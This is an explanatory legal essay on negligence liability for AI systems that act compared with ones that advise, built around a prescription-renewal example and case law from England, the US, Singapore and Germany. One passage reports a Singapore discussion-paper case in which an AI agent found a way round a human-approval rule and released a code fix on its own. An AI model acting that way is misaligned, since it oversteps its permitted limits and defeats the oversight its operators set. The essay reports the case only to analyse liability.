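# Should an AI system that acts be held to a higher standard of care than one that advises?

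## What changes when software acts instead of advising

In negligence law, a duty of care is a legal obligation to take care not to harm a particular person or class of people. The standard of care is the conduct that duty requires, usually what a reasonable person or professional would do in the circumstances. Judges developed both ideas for people such as drivers, builders, doctors and accountants who give advice. Artificial intelligence (AI) complicates them because the same software can now either recommend a step that a person then takes or take the step itself. Lawyers in England, Singapore and the United States have begun to argue about whether acting calls for more care than advising, and from whom.

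### One renewal, two versions

A patient at a clinic takes metformin, a common diabetes drug, 1,000 mg twice a day. Her refills have run out, so she requests a renewal. The kidneys clear metformin from the body, and if they stop working properly, a dose that suited her last year could cause lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Three weeks ago a hospital test showed that her kidney function had fallen sharply, and the result reached the clinic as a scanned letter. The clinic's software checks her record, misses the letter, and classes the renewal as routine.

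In one version of the story, the software recommends the renewal to a doctor. In the other, it sends the renewal to the pharmacy.

*Prescription Renewal Request Reviews by Student Pharmacists in a Family Medicine Clinic* (Prudencio and Kim, 2021) describes a careful routine for handling such requests at a clinic in Hilo, Hawaii, with metformin as the example. A student pharmacist opened the patient's chart, checked for drug interactions, and looked at the kidney and liver results to see whether the dose was safe. The student then checked the blood-sugar results and whether the patient had a follow-up appointment. A supervising pharmacist vetted any change the student wanted to suggest, and the patient's own physician or nurse practitioner made the decision, so three people had a reason to open the chart. The table shows where a person could stop the error in each version.

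| Point on the way to harm | Software recommends | Software renews |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the software | Developer and clinic can insist on a recent kidney test | The same |
| Request arrives | A nurse or pharmacist can open the chart | Nobody has to look |
| Decision | The doctor can find the letter and refuse | No person decides |
| Pharmacy | The pharmacist can query the order | The same |
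| At home | The patient can mention the hospital test, or report symptoms | The same |
| Later audit | A reviewer can cancel the order, perhaps too late | The same |

The renewing version removes two checks, the only ones at which a person has this patient's chart open before she gets the tablets. The pharmacist remains, and pharmacists do catch errors. *Prescribing Errors and Pharmacist Interventions in Paediatric Primary Health Care* reports that more than a quarter of outpatient prescriptions at a centre in Saudi Arabia contained an error, and that staff, often pharmacists, intercepted most of the errors before they reached the child. But most of those were dosing errors, which a pharmacist can find by recalculating the dose. Nothing on a metformin renewal shows that the patient's kidneys are failing. American dispensing records list what a patient collected and do not reliably include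 laboratory values, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), so a pharmacist who looked this patient up there would see somebody stable on a steady dose.

### From advising to acting

An advising system's output has no effect until a person decides to act on it. An approval-based system prepares an action and carries it out once a person approves. An acting system carries out actions without a person approving each one. The clinic could buy any of these. If the doctor reads "renew, same dose" and writes the order herself, the software is advising. If the software fills in the order and waits for her to click, it is approval-based, and clicking is much less work than writing the order.

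*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) compares drafting an email with booking a flight. A user who asks a language model to draft an email still decides whether to send it. But when the user tells an agent (an AI system that plans and carries out several steps with software tools) to book the cheapest flight, they may find that it has compared airlines, entered the payment details and bought the ticket.

A single agent can fall into every category during one task. The clinic's agent might summarise the chart for the doctor, draft the renewal for her to sign, and then, without asking anyone, text the patient to keep taking her tablets. Yao therefore wants courts to classify the step that caused the harm rather than the incident as a whole. If the text message harms the patient, the fact that a doctor signs the prescriptions does little to help the clinic's defence.

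A change of settings can also turn a system that advises into one that acts. A doctor with eighty requests left at six in the evening may switch on automatic prescription renewal for "stable" patients. Regulators can also plan the change. In a Utah pilot, physicians first approve each AI renewal before it goes out, and in a later phase they review it afterwards (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). Sometimes the change happens without anyone intending it. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a case in which an agent had fixed a bug in a company's code. The head of engineering was supposed to authorise the change but was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way round the approval rule and released the fix.

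### Negligence in four elements

Several parties could end up in court over the metformin. The developer built the system, and is often a chain of firms that separately supply the underlying model, the tools and the finished product. The clinic is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system into use. The user is whoever instructs it, here the doctor or a nurse. The patient is a third party, someone affected by the system who neither chose nor instructed it. If she had typed her request into the clinic's chatbot, she would be a user too, and some of the analysis would change.

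Someone who sues in negligence has to establish a duty of care, a breach of it, causation, and recoverable damage. IMDA's working group of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community found these elements broadly consistent across common law jurisdictions.

To decide whether someone owes a duty of care, Singapore courts ask whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable, whether the two parties had a close enough relationship, and whether any policy reason counts against a duty. The patient's doctor and clinic easily meet this test, but it is harder to show that the developer does. The group discussed an invented case in which a personal-assistant agent hacks a cloud company, and worried that a duty on the agent's provider towards every stranger would amount to a duty to the whole world. A developer of prescribing software at least knows which class of people will take the drugs it prescribes.

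Breach means falling below the standard of care, as the clinic may have done if it switched the software on without finding out whether it could read scanned letters. Causation means that the harm would not have happened without the breach. This is hard to show when the software only recommends, because a doctor's decision comes between the software and the harm, and she might have signed even without the software.

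A patient can recover for damage only if they can prove it and it is not too remote, which in negligence usually means that the defendant could have foreseen harm of that type. Abungu (2026) expects this test to cause difficulty when an agent directly causes an injury, because its specific errors can be nearly impossible to anticipate. The parties will dispute how to describe the harm, with claimants pointing to the general risk and defendants to the unusual event. On the group's account, Singapore law helps the claimant somewhat because the type of harm has to be foreseeable but the exact way it happens does not. Nobody could have predicted that the software would skip that one letter, but harm from a drug that failing kidneys cannot clear is an obvious risk of careless renewals. An agent with access to someone's whole computer is a much harder case, since it may do harm of a type nobody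 anticipated.

Lactic acidosis is a physical injury, which negligence law treats differently from financial loss. Suppose the software renews an expensive brand that the patient's insurance does not cover, and she pays $600 for tablets that work no better than the old ones. Lawyers call this purely economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury to the claimant or damage to her property. (Wages she misses while in hospital with acidosis are different, because they follow from an injury.) *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains that US negligence law imposes a duty to take care against economic or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a careless developer's AI sales agent malfunctions and defrauds a customer, the customer has no claim against anybody under settled negligence doctrine. Much of what office agents do is paying, ordering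 and booking, so a rule that protects the metformin patient from physical injury may not protect the people those agents harm.

### Duty, care and loss

People who ask whether AI systems that act should be held to a higher standard of care are often asking three questions: whether anyone owes a duty, what reasonable care then requires, and how the parties share the loss. The answer to one may not settle the others.

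Whether the clinic has a duty hardly depends on which version it bought. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. Its non-binding statement of July 2026, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, includes the case of an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, which buys an AI diagnostic tool. According to Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), the trust cannot escape liability to a harmed patient by blaming a defect on the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care it has taken on. By that reasoning, it makes no difference whether the tool advised or acted.

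The developer's position is less settled. If its software only advises, a claim against it will probably depend on reliance, meaning that somebody acted, or held back, because of the advice. If the software sends the order itself, the claim no longer involves the doctor's reliance. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) accordingly treats liability for voluntary reliance on an agent separately from the external liability of its developer and deployer. Regulators in Utah thought that a company whose AI helps issue prescriptions is exercising the kind of clinical judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice claims, and they wanted the company to remove disclaimers saying otherwise.

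Reasonable care demands more when the software acts than when it advises, though the legal standard can stay the same. A driver owes the same reasonable care on an empty motorway and outside a school at three in the afternoon, but that care requires her to go slower outside the school. If a doctor reads every recommendation, reasonable care from the clinic might mean showing the date and value of the last kidney test beside the recommendation and leaving her time to look. Once the software sends renewals itself, somebody has to build the doctor's check into it. That could mean refusing to renew metformin without a recent kidney result, and handing over to a person whenever the record contains a document the software cannot read. It would certainly mean testing all of this before the first real patient.

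It is hard to say how much care is enough. IMDA's group generally agreed that a party falls short if it has too few safeguards in the area it controls, and that a deployer can also fall short by choosing the wrong use for an agent, but it could not say what level of safeguards is reasonable. Ordinary human practice is an unreliable benchmark too. In most US states, a pharmacist who cannot reach the prescriber may refill a non-controlled long-term drug from the dispensing history alone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy therefore argued that requiring an AI system to have the full medical record would hold it to a standard that several conventional channels do not meet, but conceded that a pharmacist can at least talk to the patient face to face.

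Taking the doctor out of the process also removes one of the people who might have paid for the harm. If the clinic and the developer were both careless, a court can divide the loss between them, and in England it can also reduce the damages of a claimant who was partly at fault, though never to nothing. If nobody was careless, English law mostly leaves the loss with the person who suffered it, as Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes. Here that person is a woman with lactic acidosis. Strict liability, under which a defendant pays without proof of fault, would shift that loss. But it sets no standard of conduct, so an argument for strict liability differs from an argument for a higher standard of care.

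### The main positions

Some writers want a stricter standard for systems that act. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that would require developers, among other things, to build in a confirmation step before any action that is irreversible, affects third parties, commits a large sum of money or has legal consequences. Applied literally, this would turn the clinic's renewing software back into a system that needs approval before it acts.

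Others reply that the ordinary standard of reasonable care already adjusts to systems that act. The UK taskforce thought existing English law was generally adequate, with much depending on how autonomous the system is and how much supervision it had or should have had. In a passage quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce said developers or deployers would very probably be liable for a system's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Most of the Singapore group also expected the common law to handle many cases, and Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for liability in the United States, provided that courts extend it to some economic and emotional harms.

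A third view is that the distinction matters less than it seems, because people follow advice without checking it. For *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care*, Oravainen, Airaksinen and colleagues (2021) shadowed five physicians in Kirkkonummi, Finland, and held group discussions with seven more. The physicians said that out-of-date medication lists, too many requests and too little time sometimes made renewal a technical task instead of a therapeutic decision. The study did not involve AI, and twelve physicians in one town cannot show how often a dangerous renewal gets through. Still, if the doctor in the recommending version approves forty requests in a morning without opening a chart, the patient gets her metformin whether the software recommends or acts, and the main difference is whose name is on the order.

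## Liability for advice: duty and reliance

When the clinic's software only recommends, the doctor gets words on a screen, such as "stable, renew same dose". Courts in England and the United States have long been slower to award damages for careless words than for careless acts.

Courts limit liability for careless advice partly because a wrong statement can mislead anyone who receives it, while a careless driver can injure only so many people. In the 1920s a firm of New York accountants certified a rubber importer's balance sheet and supplied 32 signed copies, without knowing who in particular would see them. A lender called Ultramares saw one, lent the importer money and lost it. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim in 1931, because Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The House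 of Lords reached a similar result in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), holding that auditors owed no duty as such to an investor that had bought shares and mounted a takeover in reliance on the audited accounts.

The other reason is that people can decide for themselves whether to follow advice. They can ignore it, check it or pay for a second opinion, whereas a pedestrian has no choice about being hit by a car.

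These reasons fit the metformin recommendation rather badly. The software advises one doctor about one named patient, so the class is hardly indeterminate. The patient who gets hurt neither sees the advice nor decides whether to follow it.

### Assumption of responsibility in England

Until 1963, an English claimant could usually recover money lost through careless advice only if they had a contract or a fiduciary relationship (one of special trust, like a trustee's) with the adviser. The House of Lords changed that in *Hedley Byrne v Heller*. *Liability in Negligence for Statement* (Fitzgerald, 1965) gives the facts. Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, had placed orders for a client on terms that made the agency personally liable for the bill. It asked its bank to find out whether the client was financially sound. The client's bank, Heller, sent favourable references "without responsibility".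 The agency went ahead and lost £17,000.

The agency also lost in court, because the bank had disclaimed responsibility, but the judges said that a duty of care could otherwise arise without a contract. Lord Reid would find one where the inquirer plainly and reasonably trusted the other party to take care, and the other party knew or ought to have known of that reliance. *Banker's Liability for Negligent Reference* quotes Lord Devlin's version, a responsibility "voluntarily accepted or undertaken". Casual remarks do not create such a duty. Three of the judges doubted that a bank giving a brief reference would owe anything beyond honesty, even without a disclaimer, and that doubt could make it harder to sue over a quick answer from a free chatbot.

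A company that sells prescription-renewal software to clinics looks much more like Lord Reid's adviser. It advertises a skill, and it knows that doctors will use the output to decide what to prescribe. It may also update the product after the sale, and the law firm A&O Shearman notes that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thought software updates could support a finding that an application's developer had assumed a duty of care. If the doctor instead pastes the patient's record into a general chatbot on her phone, the developer may not know that anyone is using it to renew metformin, and it is harder to call her reliance reasonable.

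### Sections 552 and 311 in the United States

American courts often start from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the common law written by judges, lawyers and academics at the American Law Institute. It is not binding in a state until that state's courts adopt it. Section 552 covers financial loss from false information, and section 311 covers physical harm from it.

| What the claimant must show | Section 552: financial loss | Section 311: physical harm |
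|---|---|---|
| False information | Given in the course of business, to guide others in their business transactions | Given to another person, on any subject |
| Lack of care | In obtaining or communicating the information | In checking the information or in how the defendant communicates it |
| Reliance | Justifiable, by the claimant | Reasonable, by whoever received the information |
| Within the protected group | The intended recipient or a limited group, in the kind of transaction the supplier had in mind | The recipient, or a third person whom the supplier should expect the recipient's action to endanger |

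The metformin patient's claim depends on section 311. Its first element, that the information was false, is already open to argument. "Renewal is routine" is false, but "no abnormal result in the laboratory feed" would be true, because the bad result arrived as a scanned letter. A developer could try to avoid liability through such careful wording. That might not work, because a true statement that misleads a busy doctor can still be careless communication.

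To prove a lack of care, the patient would have to show more than the missed letter, such as a failure to test the software on charts full of scanned documents, which any clinic has.

Reliance is harder to judge. If the developer sold the software as reading the whole chart, the doctor could reasonably trust it. If the screen showed that three documents were unread, she probably could not. If she signs every metformin renewal out of habit without looking at the recommendation, she has not relied on it, so the claim fails even though the software was wrong and the patient is in hospital.

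The patient need not have relied on anything herself. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), California's Supreme Court applied section 311 to school officials who had written glowing references for a colleague despite allegedly knowing of sexual misconduct complaints against him. A student he allegedly assaulted at his next school could sue, even though she had never seen the references, because the school had relied on them when it hired him.

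Section 552 is much narrower. The patient who pays $600 for a brand her insurer does not cover is not making a business transaction, and her doctor, who relied on the software, lost nothing. If the software indicates that an insurer will reimburse a $600 injection, and the clinic buys and administers it but the insurer refuses to pay, the clinic has a plausible claim unless its contract with the developer rules one out. The clinic relied, in business, on information meant to guide that purchase.

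### How much of the loss the adviser pays

An adviser who owes a duty of care is not necessarily liable for every loss that follows. The leading English case, *South Australia Asset Management Corporation v York Montague* (1996), usually called SAAMCO, concerned valuers who had overvalued property for lenders shortly before the market fell. According to The Lawyer's *The top 10 cases of 1996*, a valuer who had advised on whether to lend at all would pay the lender's whole loss, including the part due to the falling market, while one who had only supplied a valuation would pay the lower of the actual loss and the overvaluation.

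Suppose a valuer puts a building worth £800,000 at £1,000,000. A bank lends £900,000 against it, the borrower defaults, and the bank sells the building for £500,000 in a slump, losing £400,000 before interest. A valuer who supplied only the figure is liable for £200,000, the amount of the overvaluation, while one who advised on the loan is liable for the full £400,000.

Lord Hoffmann explained the limit with the example of a mountaineer, quoted in *Limits of Damages for Negligent Valuations*. A doctor carelessly declares a climber's knee fit. The climber goes on an expedition he would otherwise have skipped and suffers an injury unrelated to the knee. The doctor is not liable, because the injury would have happened even if the knee had been sound.

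The line between information and advice proved hard to draw, and the UK Supreme Court loosened it in *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2021). Grant Thornton, an accountancy firm, had negligently told a small building society that it could use "hedge accounting", a method that kept swings in the value of its interest-rate swaps from showing in its accounts. When the error came to light, the society had to close out the swaps at a cost of more than £32 million. The lower courts had held that this loss fell outside the firm's duty. The Supreme Court asked instead what the advice was for. Its purpose was to establish whether the society could run its business model within the regulator's capital rules, and the society had suffered the harm that sound advice would have helped it avoid. The court held the firm liable but reduced the damages by 50% because the society had been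 overambitious in its use of the model. The court's summary warns against a "rigid rule" and keeps Lord Hoffmann's question (would the loss have happened if the advice had been right?) as a cross-check. New Law Journal goes further, describing the decision as sweeping the old distinction away.

On the same day, the court applied this approach to medicine. In *Khan v Meadows*, a woman had asked her doctors whether she carried the haemophilia gene, and a GP wrongly led her to believe that she did not. Her son was born with haemophilia and unrelated autism. She would not have continued the pregnancy had she known. She recovered the extra costs of the haemophilia but not those of the autism, because the consultation had been about haemophilia.

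So the purpose of the clinic's software matters. If the doctor uses it only to look up the latest kidney result and it shows last year's, the developer might be liable for the lactic acidosis but not for an allergic reaction to the same tablets. If the software is meant to advise on whether the renewal is safe, that arguably includes checking for allergies. If the software sends the renewal itself, the developer will struggle to argue that it supplied only one fact among several, because the software made the whole decision.

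### Books, charts and chatbots

Some American claimants have tried to avoid having to prove negligence by arguing that defective information is a defective product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom gatherers had used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat, and both needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court for the western United States held that the ideas and expression in a book are not a product, and that the publisher had no duty to investigate whether the book was accurate. It feared that liability would discourage people from publishing.

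Jeppesen, which publishes charts for pilots, did worse in court. One of its charts for landing at Las Vegas had two diagrams of the same size, one covering 15 miles around the airport and the other only three. Every number was correct, but the diagrams appeared to be drawn to the same scale. After an airliner crashed on its approach, the same appeals court treated the chart as a defective product in *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981). In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), Jeppesen objected that the landing procedure on its chart came from the government. The court held Jeppesen liable anyway, reasoning that it had turned a written procedure into a graphic of its own.

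In *Winter* the judges reconciled these decisions by comparing a chart to a compass and the mushroom guide to a book on how to use a compass. A pilot descending through cloud reads an altitude off the chart and flies it, with no argument to weigh and often no time to weigh one. But the distinction is weaker than the judges suggested, because the mushroom gatherers also used their book as an instrument and, like the pilot, could not test its answer before relying on it. Concern for free expression explains the decision better than the nature of books does. The judges did mention that software which fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product, and a field in a patient's record that reads "renew: yes" is closer to a compass than to an encyclopaedia.

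*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first prominent test of liability for chatbots. Megan Garcia sued in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to a character on the Character.AI app, died by suicide in 2024. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Orlando, Anne Conway, declined to hold at that early stage that the output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as an alleged failure to verify users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case left only a trial judge's preliminary ruling, which no jury tested and no appeal court reviewed.

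### Air Canada and Google

The best-known decision on AI advice is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot told a traveller whose grandmother had died that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after flying, but another page of the airline's site said they could not. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (quoted in Schneier 2026, *AI and Liability*). British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this defence and found negligent misrepresentation. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that the traveller did not have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded damages of about C$650. Wong, in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, points out that the tribunal cited no authority for the duty of care it found, so the decision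 has been less influential in law than its fame suggests.

English law would probably reach the same result. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the UK taskforce thought a court would probably treat a chatbot's statements as the business's own if the business had presented the bot as speaking for it. Someone who merely passes on text as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about its accuracy, probably has no responsibility for it. The taskforce would judge negligence by the care taken in design, testing and deployment, and not by the false statement alone.

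The German case went further. Two Munich publishers found that a Google search for one of their names plus the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, produced an AI summary saying the firm was known for dubious practices. The summary had confused them with unrelated companies, and the first source it listed, a law firm's article, mentioned neither publisher. On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop making most of the claims. Google had relied on earlier rulings that protect search engines because they only point to other people's pages. The judges held that the summary was Google's own statement because it combined sources into assertions that none of them contained. The American court reasoned similarly about Jeppesen turning a government procedure into a chart.

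Google also argued that users could follow the links and that they knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a false statement is still actionable even if more research would expose it. German law already protects people from misleading headlines, even though readers could read the article. The judges added that the summaries would lose much of their usefulness if everybody had to check every link. This reasoning applies to more than search. A company that sells a product because it saves people the trouble of checking cannot easily defend itself by arguing that they should have checked.

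Still, this was not a negligence case. The publishers sought an injunction to protect their commercial reputation, which German law allows without fault, and they had not relied on the AI answers themselves. Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026). Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, counts rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm as agreeing with Munich's and sees German courts converging. That conclusion looks premature, because on 1 June a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results. The court reasoned that users understand the results as summaries of other people's websites, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). Germany's Federal Court of Justice may settle the matter, since the Hamm court allowed an appeal.

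### When disclaimers work

The Munich judges noted that Google's summary contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so they did not decide whether a visible warning would have helped Google. In *Hedley Byrne* a disclaimer defeated the claim, but there one business had asked a bank for a free reference, and the bank included the disclaimer in its answer.

Ordinary consumers get more protection in England. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a surveyor inspected a modest house for a mortgage lender and failed to notice that the chimneys had lost their support. The buyer had paid for the report and relied on it, and the chimneys later fell through the roof. The House of Lords held the surveyor's disclaimer unreasonable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, partly because buyers of such houses could seldom afford a second survey. English legislation also prevents a business from excluding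 liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. A disclaimer under the metformin recommendation would therefore not protect a negligent developer from a claim by the patient, who in any case never saw it.

Wong thinks it would be odd if a person who gave detailed legal or medical advice for a fee could eliminate her duty of care with a general disclaimer, and sees no reason to treat a chatbot's provider differently. But a provider should not be liable for whatever a user tricks the bot into producing. Wong expects English courts to consider everything the provider and the bot represented, as well as the service's intended purpose.

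A warning can still matter if it contains useful information. A doctor who reads "Three scanned documents not read, the latest from the hospital" knows what to open, whereas "AI can make mistakes" gives her no reason to open this chart rather than the previous one. If she gets the specific warning and signs without opening the documents, her reliance looks unreasonable, and the developer has a better argument that it took care.

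### When nobody relies on a statement

Now let the software send the renewal itself. The doctor's reliance drops out of the patient's claim, and the other elements of negligence remain.

Reliance matters in advice cases because words do no physical damage until somebody acts on them. Reliance links the statement to the harm, so a claimant who can show another link does not need to prove it. For example, a pedestrian suing a van driver does not have to prove that she relied on him to brake. Likewise, a third party does not have to prove reliance when an AI agent deletes their files or an automated vehicle hits their car.

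English courts do not always require an injured third party to have relied on the statement at issue. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty to a passenger injured in it, whether or not the passenger had relied on the certificate. Removing the human step therefore changes less for the metformin patient than it first seems, because she never had to prove her own reliance. The change spares her from proving that her doctor relied on the software and from arguing about whether the doctor's decision broke the chain of causation between the software and the injury.

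There is still some reliance when an AI system renews prescriptions automatically. The clinic may have switched on automatic renewals because a brochure promised that the software read whole charts, and the clinic could sue the developer over that promise. The pharmacist also relies on the order as a sign that somebody competent approved it.

In England, according to Pinsent Masons, the UK taskforce thought developers were more likely to be liable the more a system can do without human input. A&O Shearman highlights a related suggestion that developers could be liable where they have created a "source of danger".

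When the loss is purely financial, though, a claimant can be worse off if the defendant acted without giving advice. Reliance on advice is one of the main grounds for a duty of care over financial loss, and somebody who received no advice cannot use it. In a case decided by the House of Lords in 2006, a tax authority had obtained court orders freezing two customers' accounts, and the bank carelessly let the money out after receiving them. The authority could not recover its loss in negligence because the bank, which had no choice about obeying the court, had not assumed responsibility to the authority. A stranger who loses money when somebody else's purchasing agent malfunctions may face the same difficulty. The agent's own user is better placed. In *Hedley Byrne* Lord Pearce drew on old cases in which people who took on a task within their profession owed a duty of skill, and those cases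 made no distinction between "negligence in act and in word". A developer that offers to do a user's buying has arguably taken on such a task.

### One wrong answer, given to millions

The law may seem to have its priorities backwards if it requires reliance for liability over advice but not over actions, because one wrong answer can reach far more people than one wrong action. Schneier cites tests from early 2026 in which about 10% of Google's AI summaries contained mistakes. With more than five trillion searches a year, that comes to 16,000 wrong summaries a second. The figure assumes that every search produces a summary, and Schneier accepts that most of the errors are benign, but even a small fraction of that number would affect a great many people.

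For a given flaw and a given number of people, a system that acts will normally do more harm than one that advises, because nobody gets the chance to ignore the mistake. A fair comparison must also count how many people each system reaches, since developers copy acting systems too. Suppose a million people read a wrong answer about metformin and kidney disease. If one in a thousand takes the drug and has the disease, and one in ten of those follows the answer without asking anybody, the answer endangers 100 people. A single wrong prescription renewal endangers one. But if 2,000 clinics install renewal software that cannot read scanned letters, and each has one patient a month whose bad result arrives that way, the flaw endangers 2,000 people every month.

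The objection does show that advisers with huge audiences should take great care. Negligence law can require this where the harm is physical injury. A drug manufacturer owes a duty to everyone who takes its tablets, however many there are, and a larger risk requires it to take more care.

The law is much weaker on claims for money. Suppose a popular chatbot gives the wrong tax deadline and 100,000 people each pay a £200 penalty. Together they lose £20 million, but the size of the audience counts against a duty of care, and hardly anyone will go to court over £200. Wong makes the same practical point about individual users suing OpenAI. An order like the one in Munich may do more good than damages here, because one complainant can get the wrong answer taken down for everybody. The Munich judges also thought that once Google had received a complaint, it could be expected to compare the summary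 with its sources, even if the error was not obvious.

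## When a human decision comes between the AI and the harm

If the clinic's doctor signs the metformin renewal, the software's developer can argue in its defence that she prescribed the drug and the software only suggested it. Lawyers call her signature an intervening choice, a human decision that comes after the defendant's conduct and before the harm. Some intervening choices free the earlier party from all liability, and judges then say that the choice broke the chain of causation. If a doctor's approval always did this, a developer would be protected from liability while its software only advised, but not once the software began to act.

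### Free, deliberate and informed acts

The best-known account of when a later choice breaks the chain of causation is *Causation in the Law*, first published in 1959 by the Oxford legal scholars H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Judges often said that causation was a matter of common sense, and Hart and Honoré tried to work out what that common sense was. When a house burns down, people blame the short circuit or the dropped cigarette, not the oxygen that the fire also needed. Hart and Honoré concluded that people trace harm back to something abnormal or to a deliberate human act, and usually stop there.

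On this view, which Summers sets out in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (2018), a later act breaks the causal link between the earlier wrong and the harm if it is free, deliberate and informed, and if the person doing it means to exploit the situation. This holds even if the later act was likely. Honoré gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005). Someone wrongfully blocks a path, so a walker has to take a more dangerous route beside a canal. If the walker falls in, the person who blocked the path caused the injury. But if a passer-by throws the walker in, it is natural to blame the passer-by alone.

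Honoré's reason is that people need some achievements and failures to be their own. A student who passes an exam needed parents, teachers and whoever paid the grant, but if they all shared the credit equally, the success would no longer be especially the student's. The House of Lords relied on Hart and Honoré in the English case *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). It held that a man who had supplied a syringe of heroin was not guilty of manslaughter when the adult who had asked for it injected himself and died.

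Critics object that Hart and Honoré relied on their own sense of how people talk. The legal scholar Jane Stapleton calls judges' appeals to common sense "an empty slogan". Summers replies that psychologists have since tested both principles in experiments and largely confirmed them, with refinements. This evidence reasonably supports the principles as a description of how people assign blame, but it does not show that courts should award compensation on the same basis. Courts also apply the principle inconsistently. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, points out that a doctor who negligently treats the victim of an assault acts freely and deliberately, yet English criminal courts regularly hold the attacker responsible for the death.

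Even this principle, the one most favourable to developers, gives the developer of the renewal software little protection. The doctor signs freely, but she does not know about the failing kidneys, because the software missed the letter and labelled the renewal routine. She is not exploiting anything either. The developer would have a much stronger defence if the doctor opened the letter, decided that the hospital's result must be a laboratory error, and renewed anyway, because the decision would then be properly hers.

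### The risks that made the conduct careless

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* uses a different test from the *Restatement (Second)*. Section 29 limits a careless defendant's liability to harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless. Section 34 applies the same limit when someone else's independent act also contributed to the harm.

The Supreme Court of Iowa adopted section 29 in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009). A couple had taken a trampoline apart and left the pieces in their yard, about 38 feet from a road. A storm blew the top onto the road, and a driver swerved to avoid it and rolled his car. The court sent the case to trial and explained the test with the Restatement's example of a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child. If the child drops the gun and breaks her toe, the hunter is not liable, because the danger that made his conduct careless was that she might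 shoot someone.

To apply the test to the metformin, a court would ask why it is careless to sell renewal software that cannot read scanned letters. The main reason is that a busy doctor may accept a wrong recommendation without finding the letter herself. Since the risk of her mistake is what made the developer's conduct careless, it would be strange if the mistake also excused the developer. The older *Restatement (Second)* reaches much the same result. The legal textbook Open Casebook explains that a later person's negligence does not cut off liability if the likelihood of that negligence is what made the defendant careless.

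American courts already reason this way when one careless health professional follows another. In the Fourth Circuit's *Mary LaClair v. Suburban Hospital, Inc* (2013), decided under Maryland law, a man was injured during physical therapy and needed surgery, after which hospital staff injured him again. The second injury was a foreseeable consequence of the first provider's alleged negligence, so it did not free that provider from liability. Kansas courts also divide liability between successive negligent providers, and they recognise a superseding cause, which ends earlier liability, only in extraordinary cases.

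In *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) question whether the Restatement describes existing law. They discuss a train driver who carelessly fails to sound the horn, after which a careless motorist pushes a stopped car onto the track. Under section 34, both are liable and a jury decides their shares. Goldberg and Zipursky object that courts often refuse to hold people liable for merely creating the conditions for someone else's wrong. An Illinois court, for instance, would not hold a man liable for co-signing a car loan even if he knew that the borrower drove carelessly.

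That objection has some force for the supplier of a general-purpose model that another company built into a clinic product. It has less force for the developer of the renewal software, because that developer sold a product that gave the doctor a recommendation about what to do for this particular patient.

A developer's better argument is that it handed the job of checking to the clinic. Under section 452(2) of the *Restatement (Second)*, the whole duty to prevent harm can sometimes pass to somebody else, whose failure then frees the first party from liability. The argument is credible if the contract assigns every scanned document to a named nurse and the developer has good reason to believe that she reads them. A line in the terms of service saying that "clinicians remain responsible for all decisions" transfers much less of the duty, especially if the advertising promises that clinicians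 won't have to check the documents themselves.

### Learned intermediaries

One branch of American law lets a professional's judgment protect a supplier. Under the learned intermediary rule, which most states apply to prescription drugs, a manufacturer can satisfy its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. The manufacturer knows the drug, but the doctor knows the patient, who cannot get the drug without a prescription. English judges have used similar reasoning. In *Holmes v Ashford* (1950), the maker of a hair dye had told hairdressers to test it on the customer's skin first. A hairdresser who knew this skipped the test, and the Court of Appeal held that the maker was not liable to the injured customer.

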